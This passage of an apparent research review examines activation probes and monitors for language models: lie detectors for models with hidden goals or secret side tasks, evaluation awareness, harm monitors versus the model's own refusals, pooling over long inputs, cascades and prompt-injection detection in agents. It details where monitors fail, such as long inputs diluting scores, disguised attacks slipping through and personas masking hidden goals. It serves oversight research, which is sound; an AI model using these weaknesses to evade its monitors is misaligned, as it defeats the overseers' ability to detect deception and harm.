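Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples, most of them models' own responses in 12 settings. They fine-tuned models to classify lies instead of fitting probes to activations. Using self-generated data was not enough by itself to produce a general lie detector. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

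Hollinsworth and colleagues instead built a very broad, mostly scripted training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Other models wrote nearly all the text. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. In two of their tests, the probes had to detect agents secretly working on a forbidden side task and fine-tuned models denying hidden goals.

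| Study | Training data | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | scripted facts, original instructions | ten datasets of the model's own responses | 0.37 to 0.98 |
| Cooney | scripted facts | prompted lies / fine-tuned lies | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Cooney | model's own responses | prompted lies / fine-tuned lies | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | mostly models' own lies | familiar / new kinds of lie | 0.95 / 0.70 to 0.75 |
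| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 28 families, mostly scripted | agents with a secret side task | up to 0.987 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 28 families, mostly scripted | eight models with hidden goals | 0.63 to 0.997 |

The breadth of the training data looks more important than who wrote it. On the side-task test, performance was still rising when Hollinsworth and colleagues used their full training set. But they also used larger probes that read several layers, and none of the studies in the table varied only the source of the responses. On the models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as their best type of probe (median AUROC 0.913 against 0.908).

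Scripted data creates another problem when different models write the lies and the honest answers. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that use text embeddings to spot deliberate underperformance. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models but only 2% when both came from the same one. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against a similar shortcut by adding scripted examples to the families in which models wrote their own lies.

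### The same denial under two personas

A truth probe's output can depend heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The system prompt specified the type of user. The probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free users.

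The probe may not be wrong. With free users the model has no such goal to act on, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona it adopts may not believe it has one. A monitor that checks each reply for lies can reasonably leave these replies unflagged. But the lack of flags would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal in any context. The auditor would need to question the model under many personas.

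### Whether the model recognises a test

Nearly all these results come from artificial tests, and a model may represent a test differently from a real conversation. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B that distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, and these probes classified current deception tests as test-like. As with probes for harm, part of this signal may be superficial. Noël found that a direction built to carry no information about testing still recovered much of such probes' published scores.

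A deception probe's scores could also shift when the model recognizes that it is being tested, and AUROC within a benchmark would not reveal this shift. For example, Cooney set thresholds on ordinary Alpaca requests, so if test-like prompts raise scores, more lies will cross the threshold in a benchmark than in deployment.

A monitor should ignore whether a prompt looks like a test, provided the model's honesty stays the same, but honesty may often change. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. The more a probe's score moved towards deployment, the more often models that had answered deceptively became honest or refused. A lower deception score after such a rewrite could therefore be correct, so researchers need to label the new responses before concluding that the deception probe failed.

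Cooney knew of no study that directly tested how recognising a test affects lie detectors, and suggested that a capable model might make its lies easier to detect during evaluation than in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a marker whenever it recognises a test. Researchers could begin by comparing a probe's scores for lies and honest answers on prompts where the model writes the marker and prompts where it doesn't, using one fixed threshold. The training might change how the model represents tests, so they would also need to check the result on an ordinary model.

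## Whether the monitor follows the request or the model's own refusal

Unlike a deception monitor, a monitor for harmful requests should not depend on how the model responds. A request for help forging invoices is equally harmful whether the model answers or refuses. The monitor should therefore ignore changes in the model's inclination to refuse, whether they occur because the developer swaps models, someone retrains the model, or a user finds more persuasive wording.

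A monitor that depended on the model's inclination to refuse would flag requests the model was about to turn down anyway and pass the ones it was about to answer. Developers hope that the activations also contain a judgment of the request that is present even when the model complies. Models' behaviour gives this some support. *SEAM* (2026) reports that, in five tests, computer-operating agents carried out 16% to 68% of the harmful tasks that, when asked separately, they had said to stop.

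### Two places to read the prompt

Chat software wraps each user message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message to open the model's turn. The model has processed the whole request by the last token of the message, so the activations there and at the last token of the template can both reflect all of it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the activations at the end of the message represent harmfulness and those at the end of the template represent the decision to refuse.

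Zhao and colleagues draw their first evidence from the model's mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model wrongly answered lay closer to harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests it wrongly refused lay closer to harmless ones it answered. At the end of the template, both kinds of mistake lay closer to requests that received the same response. They acknowledge that this second pattern could also arise if the model had simply misjudged those requests.

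Zhao and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to favour negative replies whatever the question. Its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

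The angle between the two directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the activations at the end of the instruction. It compares a request with the average harmful and average harmless training example at every layer:

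score(x) = average over layers ℓ of [cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ(harmful)) − cos(h_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ(harmless))]

Latent Guard flags a request if its score is at least 0. On persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness signal, and a monitor needs a signal that stays stable when the model's refusal behavior changes.

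### Separating a judgment from a plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested these claims on 15 open models. (This is not the Mishra team that studied medical answers.) They describe a monitor's score as a mixture:

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

A monitor's score can be modeled as aJ + bP + ε, where J is a judgment of the request, P is the model's propensity to refuse, and ε is everything else. The monitor is an independent check on the model only if b is small. The scores alone aren't enough to estimate a and b, because the same features of a request affect both J and P. A high AUROC on harmful and harmless requests doesn't show that b is small either. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so a monitor that used only P would also have a high AUROC.

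Mishra and colleagues instead used requests on which models disagree. For models A and B, they took the requests that exactly one of the two refused. They then calculated π_AB, the AUROC with which A's monitor ranks the requests that A refused above those that A answered, and π_BA, the same quantity for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

An example with invented scores shows why Π is zero when both monitors give the same scores. In the last two columns, each monitor instead adds 4 to the shared score when its own model refuses.

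| Request | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 2 | 6 |

There are four ways to pair a request that A refused with one that A answered. The shared score puts the refused request higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so every pair in the right order for A is in the wrong order for B. π_BA is therefore 0.25 and Π is 0. With the scores in the last two columns, π_AB is 1, π_BA is 0.75 and Π is 0.75.

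The maximum Π is 1, but Mishra and colleagues labelled refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, and errors in those labels lower the values one can expect. For reference, they also calculated Π for the probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, and got 0.45 to 0.49.

A Π of zero does not prove that a monitor detects harm. The shared scores in the table could reflect a judgment of the four requests, but they could equally reflect a tendency to refuse that both models learned from similar safety training. If two models tended to refuse anything that mentions poison, monitors that detect this tendency would still have a Π of zero. The models' plans do differ, since every pair disagreed on between 115 and 317 of 1,048 prompts, but the test can detect only the part of a plan that differs between models.

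### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 probes, each a different combination of method, training set and token position. Their main test set has 1,712 harmful prompts reworded with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers (surrounding text meant to get past a model's refusals). It also has 536 harmless prompts, some inside the same kind of wrapper and others with alarming words, as in "assassinate procrastination". On prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the scores were too close to rank the probes.

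A model's refusals act as a harm detector whose threshold can't be adjusted. The median model refused 32.1% of the reworded harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Any probe can catch more harmful prompts than that by flagging more prompts of both kinds. To compare probes with refusals fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught.

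The precaution makes a large difference. With the threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts instead, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that the models had answered, and 79% of those in jailbreak wrappers. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, so the high rates on their own are not strong evidence that a signal of harmfulness persists when the model complies.

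The table gives medians over the 15 models at the matched rate. The word-count classifier weights single words and pairs of words, and the sentence-embedding classifier uses text embeddings.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | its reply | – | 32.1% | – |
| Latent Guard | end of instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe | end of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% | 0.09 |
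| Latent Guard | end of template | 0.78 | 43.9% | 0.42 |
| Word-count classifier | text | 0.75 | 23.9% | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | text | 0.79 | 32.7% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 39.5% | 0 |

### The end of the instruction: independent but weak

Latent Guard's scores at the end of the instruction depend little on whether the individual model refuses. Its Π was 0.05 on this test set and 0.04 on a second one. The scores depended most on the model's decision when prompts were harmless. In six of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse often, the score separated the harmless prompts the model refused from those it answered, even among prompts that equally many other models had refused.

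As a harm detector, Latent Guard ranked prompts worse than the word-count classifier in every model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the word-count classifier had 2,000 training examples per class and Latent Guard had only 100. But giving Latent Guard 2,000 examples raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe, trained on the same 2,000, did much better than Latent Guard but hardly better than the sentence-embedding classifier. So for most of these prompts, the probe learned little about harm from the activations that it couldn't have learned from the text.

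Persuasive framing is an exception. On those prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. The models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while most activation probes caught more, up to 26% for a probe at the end of the instruction. The models refused 64.8% of requests with slang, misspellings and similar changes, and most of these probes caught fewer. The overall result therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts, which included 750 with persuasive framing, 662 with slang and similar changes, and 300 in jailbreak wrappers. A developer worried mainly about persuasion has more reason to use a probe at the end of the instruction than the totals suggest.

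In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Latent Guard easily beat Llama Guard 3 on persuasive prompts. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 had the higher AUROC on such prompts, by a median of 0.119. Thresholds probably explain much of this conflict. Persuasive framing hardly affected how well Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but at its usual threshold it flagged only 11% of the framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged.

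The way Zhao and colleagues identified harmful requests that the model would answer is also a problem. For the position at the end of the instruction, they ran the model without the template tokens, which reduces refusals. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that it mostly makes the replies incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens raised the number of apparently accepted harmful requests from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

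### The end of the template: accurate but dependent

Moving Latent Guard to the end of the template, with the same training prompts, raised the share of harmful prompts it caught from 22.5% to 43.9%. Compared with each model's own refusal, the median gain was 7.4 percentage points. This is smaller than the difference between the two medians in the table because the median model differs between rows. The gain over refusal was clear in 12 of the 15 models, and no model showed a clear loss.

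But Π rose to 0.42, close to the reference value for refusal. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered and Gemma-3-12B refused. At this position, Latent Guard passed the request in Llama but flagged the same request in Gemma.

The dependence appears partway through the model. In the first 40% of layers, the scores at the end of the template are as independent as those at the end of the instruction. Π then rises through the later layers, and the detection advantage over refusal starts at about the same depth. No single layer gave Latent Guard both independence and better detection than refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found a compatible pattern in Sarvam-30B, where harmful and harmless prompts separated most clearly at layer 9, well before the late layers that matter most for refusal.

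A probe that reads the refusal decision can still catch more than the refusals do, because it gives a continuous score. If the model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, and the probe catches a share h_ref of those and h_ans of the rest, then

gain over refusal = (1 − r)·h_ans − r·(1 − h_ref)

With the median values, the probe gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, from prompts counted as answered, and loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, from refused prompts that it misses. All of the gain therefore comes from prompts counted as answered, and many of those were miscounted. When Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals whose wording was not on the list of refusal phrases. When asked for statistics supporting a stereotype, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence exists.

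Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies to prompts that the probe had flagged but that counted as answered. Three or four of the replies complied outright, so some of the gain is real, but 12 replies are too few to estimate how often the probe catches full compliance.

As the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe's gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points to −2.5, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the probe were detecting a judgment of harm, the extra harm labels should have improved it. They apparently made it rely less on the refusal decision, which had been its best evidence.

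### Independence without better coverage

Of the 38 probes, every one with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal by a median of 4 to 10 points. No probe with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain above about 3 points, and none had a Π in between. The probes share methods and training data, so they are far from 38 independent results. They also do not include probes that combine many tokens, which might detect a judgment spread across the prompt.

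Harmful requests remain detectable after the refusal direction is removed, but this does not show that a monitor would be independent of refusal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removes the refusal direction from the activations of four models and fits new probes, which reach AUROCs of 0.949 to above 0.991. But refusal may involve several directions, so removing one may not remove all of it, and a test in which harm and refusal nearly always coincide cannot show which of them the new probes detect.

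A monitor that never reads the model's decision can still miss the requests that the model fails to refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness while keeping their intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, Latent Guard, applied at the end of the instruction, caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 24% of those it answered.

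Explicit wording raises both the model's tendency to refuse and the monitor's score, which is enough to produce this overlap. Π could miss this effect entirely, because every model receives the same wording. Combining monitors also didn't help much. At a shared false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair of monitors beat the best single monitor when a request was flagged if either one flagged it.

Karne reduced the problem in Qwen3Guard, a guard model, by training it on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness. Detection of the indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. Training on the harmful versions alone raised it to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. When Karne instead trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording and harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench, detection fell from 24% to 4%, apparently because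 the guard had learned to treat indirect phrasing as harmless. Karne didn't retrain any internal monitors, so it is unclear whether the same training would work for a probe.

A developer who wants an independent check can also use a separate model. Llama Guard 3 clearly outperformed the model's own refusal for nine of the 15 models. Jev, a commercial model that estimates the answer to a yes-or-no question, caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts, including about half of those counted as answered. However, it requires an extra call for every prompt.

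Reading the reply may take fewer resources. Chua and colleagues found that some rewordings lower the harm signal in the prompt, but the signal reappears, at least partly, in activations from the first 32 tokens of a harmful reply. They did not measure how many harmless replies a monitor reading those activations would flag.

A monitor whose policy concerns the model's behaviour should follow the model's decision. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the activations that produced the answer, and others used activations from the same exchange after the researchers paraphrased it, changed its format or added a system prompt. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the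 best alternative. They helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed what the model did.

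## Long inputs, many turns and real traffic

Most of the prompts discussed so far are a sentence or two long. A running service also receives whole code repositories, conversations with dozens of turns, and the output of tools that an AI agent has called. Surrounding a harmful request with harmless text doesn't make it less harmful, so the monitor should ignore length. But length can still change the monitor's decision, depending on how the developer combines the scores of thousands of tokens.

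### From token scores to one decision

Suppose a monitor averages its scores over all tokens and fires when the average is above 0. An input of 10,000 tokens contains ten harmful tokens that score 5, and the other 9,990 score −1. The average is (50 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −0.99, so the monitor misses the harmful request. It would catch the same ten tokens only in an input of fewer than 60 tokens.

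A monitor that takes the maximum finds them at any length, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token scores above the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm on n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.00001, this is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 100,000.

A rolling window is a compromise in which the monitor averages the scores of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest such average. If the ten harmful tokens are next to each other, the highest average is 5, however long the input is. A single stray token that scores 5 gives an average of only −0.4, so a false alarm requires at least two such tokens within ten. For the 100,000-token input, the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to about 0.01%. This assumes that stray high scores are independent, but in a long, legitimate discussion of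 malware they would cluster.

The best rule also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that plain and weighted averages worked better than the maximum, probably because the stakes depend on the whole text. For false answers, where a single wrong name can be enough to make the answer false, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum beat the average in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

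David and Fomin append an instruction to the input and read the activation once, after that instruction, so they have no scores to combine. Their monitor then depends on how much information about a harmful passage reaches the end of the input.

### Inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on their cyberattack monitor for Gemini. They made long inputs by adding code repositories to ordinary coding requests and to attacks. The ordinary inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

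| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests and short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Long everyday requests and long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Existing jailbreaks and newly disguised attacks | no | no | yes |

They chose each threshold on the validation data, which contains only short prompts, so the same threshold had to work for all the other inputs in the test.

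They compared four main ways of scoring an input. Below, xⱼ is the activation at token j, yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to xⱼ, and w, q and v are learned vectors.

- Mean: (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ
- Attention: Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)
- MultiMax: maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)
- Rolling window: the attention formula applied to every run of ten tokens, followed by the maximum

The attention and MultiMax probes each calculate their own formula several times with different vectors and add the results. In the attention formula, v·yⱼ is a token's score and exp(q·yⱼ) is its weight, so the probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token in the example has a weight of 148 (q·yⱼ = 5) and each harmless one a weight of 1, the score is 2.6 for an input of 1,000 tokens but −0.2 for one of 10,000.

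The table shows error rates for these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and classified it.

| Monitor | Long everyday requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
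| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes fire too often on long inputs, but their results show the opposite.) MultiMax found nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. The rolling window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without any long training examples. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

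Using the maximum can also produce many false positives. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum for testing, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long everyday requests. They used one threshold for all lengths, so it is unclear how much a separate threshold for long inputs would have helped.

The mean probe's results probably understate how well averaging works, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work.

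### Conversations that turn harmful

A monitor should ignore the number of turns in a conversation but must respond to what those turns contain. The multi-turn attacks in Kramár and colleagues' data begin innocently and become malicious, so the correct label changes partway through. The matching hard negatives develop in a similar way but never become malicious. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of the attacks and flagged 11.5% of the hard negatives. The 11.5% figure is imprecise because the reported rates imply a test set of only 61 hard negatives.

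Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires diverse training data as well as a suitable architecture. Adding long inputs to their attention probe's training data also reduced the share of multi-turn attacks it missed from 35.9% to 29.3%, which supports their conclusion.

No method reliably caught disguised attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro created these by hiding each attack in a story, and an automatic judge checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of them, although it caught nearly all the existing jailbreaks, which alter a prompt in fixed ways. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the disguised attacks. An attacker who kept rewriting a prompt until it got through would probably succeed more often than these single rewrites did.

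Changing labels also complicate training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built to score an exchange while the model is still writing. Each training exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. They instead weight the error at each position t by

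exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score of the latest 16 tokens. Low-scoring positions then count for little, so the probe can give the opening a low score without a large penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

### Evidence from several windows

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes of this kind still raise false alarms when legitimate conversations contain specialist terms from biology or chemistry. Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and its training penalises scores that vary widely within a harmless exchange. They report that detection at a 1% false-alarm rate improved by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes.

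The eight windows may not be separate pieces of evidence, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and one token with an extreme score can raise all eight. Each part of the method also brought only a modest gain in a test on chemical requests with Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the top windows raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, and the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Repeated runs varied by more than two points.

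The method beat Cunningham and colleagues' probe by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. The gain may be small because short texts contain less sustained evidence, according to He and colleagues, though those datasets also had looser labels. The method still fails on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where high scores cluster and a window offers little protection.

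### From synthetic training data to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes monitor entirely on text written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets, most of them written by people. These included medical notes, conversations with assistants and requests involving tools. The monitor's average AUROC was above 0.91, and it transferred much better than many of the harm and deception probes did.

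The probes generalize partly because of their training data. GPT-4o wrote the examples in four languages, four tones and several formats, at lengths from about 20 to 200 words. Probes trained on one variety and tested on another lost little accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues also used a classifier based on word counts to remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The variety and the filtering make it harder for a probe to succeed by learning form or vocabulary.

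But the test was also easier than real traffic. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual stakes, although those labels agreed fairly well with human ones. McKenzie and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of both sets. No test input was longer than 4,000 tokens, while the average long request in the Gemini tests was more than 200 times that length.

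A monitor can also infer a lot about a conversation's stakes from its subject. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retested monitors on data from this benchmark. A classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, almost the same as the activation probe's 0.945. The activations were more useful with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. The text classifier then caught 38% of high-stakes cases, the probe 50%, and the two combined 64%.

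McKenzie and colleagues' probes also transferred incompletely. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved them, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. In hand-written tests, the words "emergency exit" made a question about a food delivery look high-stakes. A request for advice on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary, as expected when the score is a weighted average.

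### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

At a strict threshold, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe misses too many high-stakes cases to work alone. A cascade instead uses the probe as a cheap filter for a more expensive classifier. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the system has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, the input passes
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides
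- if the score is at least τ₂, the system flags the input

A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The cascade sent only a small share of inputs to Flash, which Kramár and colleagues report as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's score with the language model's. This rule suits their test sets, where half the examples are high-stakes and the median therefore falls near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, attacks are rare and the median input is an ordinary harmless request, so the rule would send the language model everyday questions. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using it in a deployed system.

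Cunningham and colleagues send every exchange that a probe scores above a single threshold to a second classifier, then base the decision on a weighted average of both scores. When they ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as a share of all traffic. That share doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many attacks got through. The better evidence on attacks comes from testers who spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

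A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass on to the language model. If the probe passes on 80% of attacks and the language model recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. A change of language or wording that lowers the probe's scores on attacks therefore weakens the cascade, however good the language model is.

### Agents and tool output

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. The formula for tokens also applies to steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. Gao therefore argues that developers should count alarms per task.

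Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. An agent attempted each case ten times, and probes predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. But with its threshold set for false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. For the main monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. The test had only 75 cases with safe attempts, and one alarm in ten attempts was enough to count against a monitor, so these figures don't predict the error rates for single runs.

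Part of the problem may be which cases a probe is trained to tell apart. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish cases in which the agent obeyed hidden instructions from all other cases. One of these probes perfectly separated cases with hidden instructions from clean ones, even when the agent had ignored the instructions. Among cases with hidden instructions, it predicted whether the agent would obey with an AUROC of only 0.67. A probe trained only on cases with hidden instructions reached 0.853, but a text classifier trained the same way reached 0.855, so activations had no advantage on this task.

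Whether hidden instructions alone should set off the monitor depends on the policy. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) deliberately uses probes to detect their presence, and Sinha reports that these probes reached AUROCs above 0.90 on unseen attacks in eight models. Such a monitor suits a developer who wants to block every contaminated document, but a developer who wants to interrupt an agent only when it is about to obey the instructions needs Sinha's second kind of training data.

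An agent can also do harm when no message looks harmful. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, compared pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe version, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information. The same edit to a tool the agent never called should make no difference. The best activation direction ranked 98% of the pairs correctly when the edit affected the tool in use, but did about as well as chance when it affected an unused one. Three guard models' own verdicts were no better than chance even for the tool in use.

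The direction for unsafe tool use was nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a monitor fitted to harmful requests may miss dangerous tool calls. Training on both kinds of harm helped mainly on benchmarks used in training. A linear probe trained on six benchmarks averaged an F1 of 80.7%, which fell to 62.6% when Jiao and Anderson excluded the test benchmark from training. The best guard model scored 61.1% on the same test. A developer whose agents use new tools should therefore expect to label transcripts involving those tools before relying on such a probe.

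## Updates, compression and numerical changes in the monitored model

A developer may install a new release of the monitored model, train it further, store its weights in fewer bits or run it on different hardware. For a monitor of requests, these changes are nuisance variation, because the text of a request can stay the same. But the developer fitted the probe's vector w to activations from one checkpoint (one saved set of model weights). If an update changes a prompt's activation from h(x) to h′(x), the frozen probe's score shifts by w·(h′(x) − h(x)), much as it can when the prompt's language changes.

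Unrelated models do not share a coordinate system for their activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. The probes did no better than chance in the paper's trivia and safety tests.

Models descended from the same base are much more alike. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to their chat versions and to versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If both classes formed round clouds of equal size, a 35° rotation would preserve 82% of the separation between them (the cosine of the angle), lowering an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. The probes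 mostly did better than this, and the size of the rotation did not predict the loss in AUROC.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared two common kinds of update, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA applies LoRA to a 4-bit model.

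Duan fitted linear probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them after five types of quantisation and seven types of fine-tuning. Duan's table covers 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
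| Quantisation tuned on sample text (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
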